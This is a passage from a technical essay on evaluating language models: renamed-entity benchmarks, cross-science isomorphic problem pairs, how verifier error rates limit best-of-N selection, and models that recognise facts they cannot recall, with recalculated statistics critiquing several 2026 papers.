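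The scores with real names probably understate what the models' weights contain. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can answer a question that uses one name for an entity but fail the same question when it uses another. The name therefore affects both whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can retrieve it.

A single search raised every score but widened the gap between real and invented names by 1 to 5 points. Whether the gap widened depends on the scale, as in Loftus's memory example. GPT-5-mini's gap grew from 21.4 to 25.4 points, while the ratio of its two scores fell from about 100 to about 2.

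Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 3 to 10 points for all four models, compared with the closed-book condition. For GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the narrowing came from higher scores on the invented versions. For gpt-oss-20b, both scores were lower than with a single search, and the gap shrank only because the real-name score fell further. Gu and colleagues note that the gpt-oss models had trouble following the format this method requires.

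The search tool worked less well with invented names. When GPT-5-mini searched once, the top five results contained 56% of the needed pages with real names and 45% with invented ones. Renaming may have removed clues from the text. In one sample page, the Locus Award for Best Fantasy Novel became "The Literary Lantern", which doesn't show that it is an award or that it concerns fantasy. The models therefore lost some information from the wording as well as their knowledge of the names.

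### When the pages are supplied

With the pages supplied, the models scored higher on the invented versions, by 9 to 10 points for the gpt-oss models but only 2 points for GPT-5-mini, which is small enough to be chance. Gu and colleagues think that real names trigger recall of memorized facts, which distracts models from the text. The answer keys could also contribute to the gap. One question with real names asks which conflict the German emperor William I took part in, and the key is the Napoleonic Wars. A model that answered "the Franco-Prussian War" from memory would be correct but score nothing. With invented names, it could only take the answer from the pages.

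A similar experiment found the opposite. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of every article by replacing names, dates and numbers under rules that kept the text consistent. For example, the new numbers of people injured and killed still had to add up to the new total. The models were always given the article with the question. All nine models scored higher on the real versions than on the invented ones, by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

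Both experiments tested gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Real names raised its accuracy by about 3 points in MemoReason and lowered its F1 score by about 9 points in SynthWorlds. One possible reason is that MemoReason's real articles use Wikipedia's own wording, which the models have probably seen in training, whereas a language model wrote the SynthWorlds pages. Another is that MemoReason changed numbers as well as names, which may have made some of the calculations harder.

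The advantage of real names in MemoReason doesn't come mainly from copying remembered answers. When models got the invented version of a reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer to the real version only 1% to 3% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers in an article. Accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half, then partly recovered as they replaced more, which suggests that mixing familiar and unfamiliar facts is itself a source of difficulty.

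Supplying all the facts therefore brings the two versions much closer in difficulty but doesn't make them equally hard, and which one is easier depends on the materials.

Gu and colleagues found a more persistent gap between real and invented names in a second task, where a model has to get from one page to another by following links. They controlled difficulty by the average number of steps a random walk would need. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target page in 51% of cases with real names and 20% with invented ones. Showing it the full text of each page it visited raised these figures to 52% and 31%. With real names, the model can guess where a link will lead, for instance that a page about Ghent will link to pages about Belgium, and the text of the current page can't fully replace that knowledge.

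### The same procedure in another science

A second way to build pairs is to keep the solution method and change the subject. The idea is older than language models. According to *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026), Simon and Hayes called two problems isomorphic if the successive situations in one correspond one-to-one to those in the other. This definition is too strict for physics, where people solve the same problem in different ways, so researchers now usually count problems as isomorphic if they require the same core principles. Problems that an expert considers equivalent may still look unrelated to a beginner.

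Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, changed the principles and tried to keep the procedure. They set four conditions for a pair:

1. The two problems come from different sciences.
2. They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values into it.
3. Each formula, constant or named thing needed for one problem corresponds to exactly one needed for the other, and swapping them turns one solution into the other.
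4. The two problems have no required knowledge in common.

In the main example, the first problem asks for the pressure of 2 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in a volume of 49.2 litres. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives 1 atmosphere. The second asks for the pH of a weak acid, given its concentration and its dissociation constant. The formula pH = −log √(K_a·C) gives about 2.9. Solving either problem means recalling a formula, substituting the values and calculating. But the gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem also needs a square root and a logarithm, so the procedures match only when described loosely.

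Abdaljalil and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 problems from existing tests and asked it to write partners in another science. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, then judged 429 candidate pairs. They rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the two problems used the same logic, drew on separate knowledge, were equally difficult and were complete. A pair passed only if every rating was at least 3.5. The researchers kept 144 of the 217 pairs that passed, spread about evenly over the six combinations of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science.

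Because Claude both wrote and judged the partner problems, the paper also checks the results without Claude's ratings, and reports that one of the 144 pairs would be rejected. This can't be right, because a pair needs every judge's approval, so removing a judge can't cause a pair to be rejected.

Two experts with doctorates also reviewed 50 candidate pairs, half of which the models had accepted. The experts agreed with each other on 42, and among those the models had wrongly accepted one pair and wrongly rejected three. The reported precision and recall imply that the models had accepted all eight pairs on which the experts disagreed, so both experts approved only 16 of the 25 accepted pairs.

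The second of two further published examples was accepted despite two flaws. Both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range. One is about people's oxygen intake and the other about the concentration of salt solutions, but both require the same statistics and no physics or chemistry, so the pair breaks the fourth condition. The answer key also lists 0.6247 for both problems, which is correct for the oxygen problem, but the answer to the salt problem is about 0.878. The judges had to say whether each answer seemed correct, but the rule for accepting pairs didn't use their responses. A model that solves both problems gets credit for only one, so its success appears to depend on the subject.

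### Whether gains from reasoning depend on knowledge

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what models gain from reasoning at length before answering. They compared five reasoning configurations with standard ones. Two comparisons used the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and the other three used different models. They counted a gain when the reasoning configuration solved a problem that the standard one got wrong. They called a gain knowledge-dependent if it occurred on only one problem of a pair, because they expected better reasoning to help with both. By this definition, 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain (91.3%) were knowledge-dependent. They conclude that, on short problems like these, reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts.

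This conclusion requires a comparison with the number of joint gains expected if gains on the two problems were independent, which the paper doesn't calculate. The last column of the table below gives that number, newly calculated from the paper's counts. For example, Qwen3-32B had 14 gains among the 144 first problems and 7 among the 144 second problems, so the expected number of joint gains is 14 × 7 / 144, or 0.68.

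| Reasoning and standard configurations | First problem only | Second problem only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
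| All | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1.92 |

If gains on the two problems in a pair were independent, we would therefore expect about 2 joint gains (1.92). There were 75 gains in total, counting both problems in each of the six joint pairs. With 1.92 joint gains, the other 71.2 gains would fall on single problems, and the share of knowledge-dependent pairs would be 71.2 / 73.1, or about 97%. The observed share was lower, at 91.3%.

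The share is high because gains are rare. If each problem has a chance g of a gain, independently of its partner, then the expected share is

2(1 − g) / (2 − g).

For g = 5%, roughly the rate in this experiment, the formula gives 97%, whatever causes the gains. Suppose reasoning improved only a model's arithmetic, and this corrected its answers to a random 5% of problems in every science. These gains would not depend on knowledge, but 97% of the pairs with a gain would still count as knowledge-dependent. The share would fall to 50% only if two thirds of all problems showed a gain.

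A pair also counts as knowledge-dependent if the standard configuration had already solved the other problem, so no gain was possible there. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation by calling the ratio an upper bound, because better reasoning might help only with the harder problem of a pair.

The six observed joint gains are about three times the expected number, and chance alone would produce six or more only about once in 70 experiments. This suggests that some gains do carry over between sciences, contrary to the paper's emphasis. QwQ-32B, which had four of the six joint gains, also clearly outscored its standard counterpart, by 4.2 points on both the first and the second problems. But six is a small number, and joint gains can have other causes, such as pairs that require the same knowledge.

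### Gains, losses and missing answers

Switching reasoning on hardly changed overall accuracy, so there may have been little real improvement to explain. Qwen3-32B got 21 more problems right with reasoning but lost 20 that it had solved without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. One would expect these numbers if the switch only made the models answer borderline problems differently. Abdaljalil and colleagues ran each problem once per configuration, so they can't tell a lasting improvement from a lucky answer. Guessing can also produce apparent gains, since 103 of the 144 pairs are multiple choice with four options. A model that guesses independently in both configurations has a 19% chance (0.75 × 0.25) of showing a gain on any such problem.

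In one comparison between different models, o3-mini gained 16 problems over GPT-4o-mini and lost 87. It also scored 19 points lower on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, but 19 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is worse at retrieving knowledge. If so, its 16 gains are an odd choice for studying the benefits of reasoning, because they are exceptions to a large overall loss.

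Across IsoSci and three other tests, 23% of the calls to the models in the three main comparisons also produced no valid response, mostly because the output reached the length limit. On IsoSci alone, most of the invalid responses came from Qwen3-32B, which had 88 out of 288 with reasoning and 86 without it, compared with 12 for o3-mini and none for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Leaving out the affected problems raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 54%. Some of its gains and losses in the full set may therefore have occurred only because an answer was cut off.

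Abdaljalil and colleagues recalculated the ratio for the three main comparisons without these problems, and it fell only from 95.3% to 94.4%, so missing answers didn't produce the high ratio. But the ratio still doesn't support the interpretation, because gains are rare in the remaining problems too, which would produce a high ratio whether or not the interpretation is correct.

### Difficulty that nobody measured

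The only evidence that the two problems in an IsoSci pair are equally difficult is ratings from three language models, which are a weak guide to difficulty for other models. The published accuracies give a partial check. Physics problems always come first in a pair and earth science problems always come second. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the physics problems and 54% of the earth science problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning solved 65% of both. With about 70 problems in each science, GPT-4o-mini's difference could be partly chance. If the difference is real, the physics and earth science problems are matched in difficulty for Gemini 2.0 Flash but not for GPT-4o-mini.

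Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*. They generated sets of physics problems that share concepts and a solution structure but vary in setting and numbers, such as a traveller dragging a backpack and a dog pulling a sled. They used 20 sets in exams for more than 220 students, and the problems differed significantly in difficulty within five of the sets. Only 5 to 20 students answered each problem, so smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed. When 17 language models answered 20 sets, the problems differed in difficulty within six of the sets.

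Of the 13 sets that both students and models answered, three were uneven for students and four for models, and two of these sets were uneven for both. The disagreement may be due partly to diagrams, which the models couldn't see, and partly to the weak relationship between how hard problems are for humans and for models.

One problem shows how a change of setting can alter what a solver needs to know. A 250 kg boat moving at 3 m/s coasts 5 metres through water with a constant drag of 150 newtons, then runs into an elastic net that stretches 2 metres and stops it. The solver must find the stiffness of the net. The boat is still in the water while the net stretches, so the drag acts over all 7 metres and the stiffness is 37.5 newtons per metre. Qwen3-32B stopped counting the drag at the net and got 187.5. The energy calculation is the same as in the other problems of the set, but this one also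 requires the everyday knowledge that water keeps slowing the boat after it reaches the net. All problems in a set use the same physics, whereas IsoSci pairs change the science as well as the setting, so difficulty probably varies more within an IsoSci pair.

### What a shared structure controls

Renaming controls the number of facts a question combines, how they connect, the type of answer and almost all of the wording. This rules out the objection that the knowledge questions were simply longer or more complicated. Pairs that keep the same procedure are matched less closely. They have roughly the same number of intended steps and usually the same answer format, but the calculations may differ, and the formulas may not be equally well known.

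Neither method controls the tested model's pass rates, how those rates are spread across questions, or how easy the answers are to verify. A trained verifier may have learned who Vancouver is named after and reject a wrong name, but it cannot judge an answer about Metronis without the pages. If best-of-N selection helped more with the real questions, the cause could be the generator's higher initial pass rate, the verifier's better knowledge, or both.

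Experimenters can rule out stored knowledge more reliably with invented names than with obscure real facts. A model that fails to name an engraver's birthday in 1,000 samples may still have the date in its weights, but it can't have the namesake of Metronis there unless it has trained on the SynthWorlds data. An experimenter could reward a model for correct closed-book answers to some of the questions about invented names and then test it on others that share no facts with them. Accuracy should stay at the level of guessing, because the verifier has given no information about the new facts. If it rises above that level, the model has probably learned to guess better from the wording of the questions, or some facts have leaked between the two sets.

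## Equalising how easily answers can be checked

A verifier can help much more on one task than on another even when the model's pass rate is the same on both. Suppose a model answers both an algebra problem and a factual question correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers to each. On the algebra problem, it also accepts 10% of the wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. On the factual question, it accepts 40% of the wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 28 wrong ones, so only 49% of the accepted answers are right.

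### The arithmetic of verifier errors

Let p be the pass rate, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of t/f, where t is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The odds start at 3 to 7 on both questions, and acceptance multiplies them by 9 on the algebra question but only by 2.25 on the factual one. An oracle verifier has f = 0, so every answer it accepts is right, however low the pass rate.

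Drawing more samples doesn't get around this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of success when a researcher draws N answers and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts none. With s = t·p + f·(1 − p), the share of all answers accepted, it is

(t·p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With one sample, this gives 27% on both questions, slightly worse than using no verifier, because the verifier sometimes rejects a right answer. With ten samples, it gives 78% on algebra and 49% on the factual question, already within about a point of the ceilings of 79% and 49%.

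At the same error rates, a smaller share of the answers a verifier accepts are correct when right answers are rare. On a question with a pass rate of 0.001, if the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, less than 1% of the answers it accepts are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a similar formula for mathematics problems. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers in that study found more wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts. Questions about facts missing from a model's weights are an extreme case of right answers being rare.

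Equal base accuracy and equal error rates therefore do not make two sets comparable if their pass rates are spread differently. In both the uniform set and the all-or-none set from earlier, 79% of the answers the better verifier accepts are right. But if a researcher draws many samples and picks one accepted answer per question, 79% of the picks are right in the uniform set and only 30% in the all-or-none set, because every accepted answer is wrong on 70 of the all-or-none questions.

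### Recomputing, running tests and recognising

A verifier can check arithmetic by redoing it. *T1* (2025) proves that a verifier with a tool for testing whether a + b = c makes no errors on sums, whatever examples it was trained on, and doesn't need to store anything from them. The tool can't check whether a derivation added the right quantities, so some wrong derivations will still pass.

The usual way to check a program is to run tests, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that these false passes limit the accuracy of repeated sampling regardless of the computing budget. The share of wrong programs that pass depends on which model wrote them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs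 by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

Neither method works on the engraver's birthday, because the verifier can check the date only against an outside record or its own memory of the fact.

An answer key makes these tasks almost equally easy to check, because comparing a date with a recorded date is no harder than comparing a number with a recorded number. But Gekhman and colleagues found that exact matching to the key missed between 60% and 81% of the correct answers to their factual questions, depending on the type of question, because the models had phrased them differently. A language model that compared each answer with the key missed almost none. Exact matching would miss fewer correct answers to algebra problems with numerical answers, so using it for both sets would make the facts look harder to verify.

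A trained verifier has no answer key, so its errors depend on what it has learned. It can't recognise a date it has never seen, though it may be able to follow an unfamiliar derivation. Even so, trained verifiers aren't always good at checking mathematics. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the answers were right, only 44% of those accepted by such a judge would be right.

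Using the same verifier on two tasks doesn't make its errors equal either. On MATH-500, a score that combines many weak verifiers picked a right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with 81% for the judges. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it picked a right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict (46–49%). Taking the majority of nine judges' verdicts instead of using one made almost no difference on MATH-500 but improved the result by up to 4.8 points on GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote often accepted them too.

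### How models learn to recognise facts

Davidson and colleagues studied when a model becomes able to check a fact. They invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One invented fact was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them. The Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families each supplied a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion). After each pass through the sentences, they asked every model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. So that a tendency to agree would not inflate the scores, they also asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The training data contained no questions.

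Every model learned to verify the facts first, and for a time it could verify them well above chance but almost never produce the answer. This gap closed with further training in most models, but the smaller Phi model kept it to the end. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it did not reveal whether a model could recall a fact or only recognise it.

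Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed quickly. Their ability to verify the facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in models that had trained longer on them.

In a third experiment, they rewrote the training sentences with a new answer to each question. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old one and the new one. The training text never stated that the old answer had become wrong. For some facts, accepting both may not be an error, since a disease can have two cures. But where only one answer can be right, a verifier that accepts both would accept outdated answers from a generator that still produces them.

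These results mean that two sets of facts with the same base accuracy can differ in how well a model can check them. Suppose the generator fails on every fact in both sets, but the facts in the first set appear a few times in the training text and those in the second never appear. A verifier trained on the same text may recognise many answers in the first set and none in the second.

### What the measures count

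Davidson and colleagues measure generation by the probability of giving the right answer. Their measure of verification is a weighted average,

(1 − α)·(share of right answers accepted) + α·(share of wrong answers rejected),

where α is the probability that the proposed answer is wrong. For their main results they set α to 0.5. A verifier that accepts everything then scores 0.5, as does one that flips a coin. They also define a corrected version, which subtracts the score of a verifier that always gives the more likely verdict.

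Without the correction, guessing alone can produce a large gap between verification and generation, because it earns about 0.5 on verification and almost nothing on generation. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small commercial model, answered none of the real factual questions described below and scored 0.39 on verifying answers to them. Its uncorrected gap is therefore 0.39, although Davidson and colleagues describe its verification as random.

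For the larger commercial models, correcting for guessing removes most of the average gap between verification and generation. GPT-5.4 scored 0.73 on verification and 0.45 on generation. If it recognised some facts with certainty and guessed on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it would have to recognise 46% of the facts to score 0.73, which is close to the 45% it could state. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 66% recognised and 65% stated. These averages combine well-known facts with obscure ones, so they can hide a gap on moderately well-known facts.

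A separate measure applies when a model checks its own answers, with α as the share of those answers that are wrong. At a 30% pass rate, α is 0.7. A verifier that rejects everything scores 0.7 by this measure but is useless for selecting answers. The verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones scores 0.69, yet it raises the share of right answers from 30% to 49%. A researcher therefore needs both acceptance rates, rather than a single accuracy figure, to tell how much a verifier would help with selection.

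### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the pattern also occurs in commercial models, whose training data is secret, using three kinds of real facts from 2002 to 2024. They expected closing prices of the S&P 500 share index to have a lot of written coverage, NBA basketball scores to have less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers to have very little. They asked models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families to state each fact, to judge the true value, and to judge an altered one.

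For events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify facts that they often couldn't state, and with the most, they could do both. Newer events reached each stage sooner than older ones, and share prices sooner than game scores. The lottery numbers never reached the last stage. The researchers only assumed the amount of coverage from topic and date, but the order matches the experiment with invented facts, where they controlled coverage.

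For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, so it was better at checking scores than at recalling them, even after correcting for guessing. Suppose two people propose different scores and one is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it would accept the true score and reject the false one 70% of the time, and do the reverse 2.4% of the time.

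More reasoning didn't improve recall and mostly changed how often the models accepted answers. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted 90% of true values, up from 82%, but failed to reject 39% of altered ones, up from 36%. If 30% of the answers being checked were right, about half of those accepted would be right at either setting. The model does not recompute anything when it thinks longer about a share price. In one published response, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a set of lottery numbers to be true on the grounds that statements in prompts of this kind are often accurate.

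A second model is not an independent check either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though they come from different companies, both accepted the same altered share price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking on Natural Questions because training had covered those facts well enough for generation to catch up with verification. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models got only 29% of its answers right. A mixture of facts that training covered well and facts it barely covered would fit better, since neither kind produces a gap between generation and verification.

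### Facts that models recognise but never produce

The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained shows how far recognition can exceed recall. They asked about 1,700 questions of four kinds: whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these kinds because each question has many possible answers but only one correct one. For each question, they defined a model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the probability that the model would produce the answer, from asking the model whether the answer is correct, or from the probe, which reads the model's internal states.

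By this definition, the probe found more knowledge than any score based on the models' outputs, by a relative 40% on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). The best output-based score was the model's own judgement of whether an answer was correct. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and it judged "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" equally favourably. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one.

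For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the list by hand, and the probe then ranked it first for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

The probe can't have learned these facts itself, because its training questions were about other people, products and books. The information that links the question to the answer must therefore come from the language model's weights, and it can be detected in the model's internal states when the model is given the answer. The probe's training also makes the result more convincing. Its correct examples were the model's first-choice answers, and its wrong examples came from random sampling. If the probe had merely learned to favour answers the model finds probable, it would have ranked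 these true answers low.

Some of the 9% could still be due to chance or to how the lists were made. The true answer was the only candidate on the list that the model hadn't written, so it could stand out for reasons unrelated to being true, such as the way a database formats names. A good control would add a false answer that the model had also never produced, such as the name of another bus manufacturer, and count how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened for 3% of the questions, the evidence for stored knowledge would be much weaker than 9% suggests.

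Best-of-N still can't recover these facts, because someone who already knew the correct answer had to add it to the list of candidates. Choosing the candidate the probe ranked highest gave 32.0% accuracy with the true answers added, compared with 23.7% without them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding correct answers to other questions might still make such facts easier to recall.

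### The choice of wrong candidates

The share of wrong answers a verifier accepts depends heavily on which wrong answers it sees. Gekhman and colleagues note that a question about someone's spouse has about 8.2 billion possible answers, and almost any scoring method would reject one picked at random. They used the models' own wrong answers instead, because those are the mistakes a verifier has to catch. In the question about the bus, the difficulty came from "BMW". If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the scoring methods would have seemed about equally good.

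Davidson and colleagues measured the effect directly with a chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The wrong songs were either random songs from the top ten or songs that had held the same rank in a nearby week. Models from both families rejected the song from a nearby week less often than the random one, particularly when it was only one week away.

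To test whether a model would reject a wrong statement, Davidson and colleagues paired the invented medicine with a real disease, asking, for example, whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that because it knows how doctors treat malaria, and it can accept the true statement just because it has seen the two invented names together. Offering another invented medicine from the training sentences as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari would be a harder test, because the model would have to know which medicine belongs to which disease. Verification might still come before generation on that test, but probably by a smaller margin.

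Comparing acceptance rates from different studies is misleading for the same reason. The table applies the formula above to three sets of measured rates, assuming a 30% pass rate.

| Verifier | What it checked | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Prices, game scores and lottery numbers | 90% | 39% | 50% |
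| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | Prices, game scores and lottery numbers | 86% | 16% | 70% |
| One of eight judges | Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 | 93% | 51% | 44% |

Facts seem easier to check than mathematics in these figures, but the two tasks used different verifiers and different kinds of wrong answers. The wrong mathematics answers were a capable model's real mistakes, whereas the wrong facts were true values that the researchers had altered at random.

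### Making the checks equal

The simplest way to equalise checking is to use an answer key for both sets and compare answers to it in the same way. This is enough for experiments on whether an oracle verifier can add knowledge, but experiments on fallible verifiers need further steps.

The first is to use the same verifier, with the same instructions and the same kind of evidence, on both sets. If the verifier receives a full derivation for the algebra problem but only a date for the factual question, part of any difference will come from the extra text. The researcher can give it only the final answers in both sets, or have the generator write out its reasoning in both. Either option removes a difference that the researcher introduced, but does not make the tasks equally easy to check.

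The wrong answers should come from the generator used in the experiment. *Variation in Verification* shows one way to do this. It sampled 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models, then gave the verifiers four right and four wrong answers from each set where possible. Verifiers rejected fewer of the wrong answers from stronger generators, while problem difficulty had no consistent effect on rejection. Acceptance rates measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's. They may also change when the model is trained, so the researcher should measure them again afterwards.

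For each set, the researcher can report the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. The researcher should also break these shares down by pass rate, because averages can be misleading. On GPQA, both of the judges' rates varied with question difficulty. Iyengar used average rates to predict that nine verdicts would give a 10-point benefit over one, but the actual benefit was 4.8 points.

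If the verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, the researcher can choose a separate passing score for each set so that the same share of right answers passes. Iyengar tried this with 19 reward models and two generators. With one fixed passing score, 16 of the models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger generator. When the passing scores were set to accept 90% of each generator's right answers, only 9 models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger generator, which is what chance would produce. The same adjustment for facts and algebra would show whether the verifier is worse at separating right from wrong on facts or just gives higher scores to all factual answers.

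Researchers can remove any remaining difference by simulating the verifier. They start with the answer key and introduce errors, for example by rejecting 10% of right answers and accepting 10% of wrong ones in both sets. Iyengar did this with the sampled answers released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling. This makes the error rates equal, but the simulated errors are random, whereas real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes.

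Repeated mistakes matter more for facts, because a model may give the same wrong date dozens of times while its wrong derivations all differ. A real verifier that accepts a wrong date once will probably accept it every time. Suppose a question has a 30% pass rate and all the wrong answers are the same date. If the simulated verifier gives one verdict per date, drawing many samples and picking at random from the accepted ones gives the right date 84% of the time. If it judges each sample separately, with the same error rates, this falls to 79%. A simulated verifier should therefore give the same verdict whenever an answer to a question is repeated.

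Equalising the verifier's error rates makes sense only when the researcher is studying something other than those errors, such as whether rewards improve recall as much as reasoning. If the hypothesis is that verifiers help less with facts because facts are harder to check, equalising the error rates would remove the effect being tested. The researcher should then leave the errors as they are and report both acceptance rates as results.

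## Tasks that need both knowledge and reasoning

Most questions in science and medicine need both facts and reasoning, as does the earlier question about an engraver's age on the day of a battle. A researcher can still estimate how much each part contributes by changing one at a time, for example by giving the model the dates.

### Recall and working as separate steps

In the simplest description, success requires both steps. If a model recalls the fact with probability r and then works correctly with probability w, its pass rate is

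p = r · w.

Suppose a knowledge-bound set has r = 0.5 and w = 0.9, and a reasoning-bound set has r = 0.9 and w = 0.5. Base accuracy is 45% on both. Supplying the facts sets r to 1, so accuracy rises to 90% on the knowledge-bound set but only to 50% on the reasoning-bound one.

Repeated sampling also separates the two sets if failures of recall persist. Suppose the model either knows the fact behind a question or doesn't, so that r is the share of questions whose fact it knows, while its errors in working vary from sample to sample. Then

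pass@k = r · (1 − (1 − w)^k),

and pass@10 is about 50% on the knowledge-bound set and 90% on the reasoning-bound set. If recall varied independently between samples too, every question would have a pass rate of 45%, and pass@10 would be 99.7% on both sets. Real models fall somewhere in between, since they sometimes recall on the twentieth attempt a fact that they missed on the first.

The mixture also determines which kind of verifier helps. Suppose that a model uses a wrong fact when it can't recall the right one. A verifier that checks only the working will accept every answer with correct working, including those that rely on a false fact. On the knowledge-bound set, 45 of 100 answers are right and another 45 combine a false fact with correct working, so half of the accepted answers are right. On the reasoning-bound set, only 5 answers in 100 combine a false fact with correct working,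 so 90% of the accepted answers are right. For a verifier that checks only facts, these two percentages are reversed.

| | Knowledge-bound set | Reasoning-bound set |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 45% | 45% |
| Accuracy with the facts supplied | 90% | 50% |
| Pass@10, each fact either known or not | 50% | 90% |
| Accepted answers that are right, verifier checks only working | 50% | 90% |
| Accepted answers that are right, verifier checks only facts | 90% | 50% |

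The 90% in the last row is less useful than it looks. If the model has either learned a fact or not, the fact-checking verifier accepts every attempt at a question whose fact the model has learned and rejects every attempt at the others. The model then answers 45% of the questions correctly however many samples it draws, and the verifier only identifies which questions to leave unanswered.

The two sets would also differ in training with rewards, which requires both right and wrong answers among the samples for a question. With eight samples per question, this happens for about 28% of questions in the knowledge-bound set and 89% in the reasoning-bound set. Two sets of mixed questions with the same base accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many questions a model can learn from.

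### When one ability makes up for the other

Multiplying r and w assumes that good reasoning can't replace a missing fact. This is true of the engraver's birthday, but not of a formula the model can derive. Multiplying may also fail for multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options, and for famous problems, where a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to work it out.

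Item response theory has a formula for each case. Let K be a model's knowledge ability and R its reasoning ability. In a compensatory formula, the abilities add up before they determine the chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(K + R))).

In a non-compensatory formula, the model has to succeed at both steps:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−K)) × 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

A model with knowledge K = −3 and reasoning R = 3 has a 50% chance of answering correctly under the compensatory formula, because its strong reasoning offsets its lack of knowledge. Under the non-compensatory formula, its chance is 4.5%. Someone who fitted the compensatory formula to questions about birthdays would predict that a model could eventually answer them all correctly through better reasoning alone.

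Giving the fact to models of different reasoning ability can show which formula fits better. Suppose this raises a strong reasoner's accuracy from 45% to 90%, and a weaker reasoner with the same knowledge starts at 15%. If the steps multiply, accuracy doubles for both models, so the weaker one reaches 30%. If the abilities compensate for each other, both models gain the same amount in log-odds, so the weaker one reaches 66%.

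### Supplying the facts and varying the model

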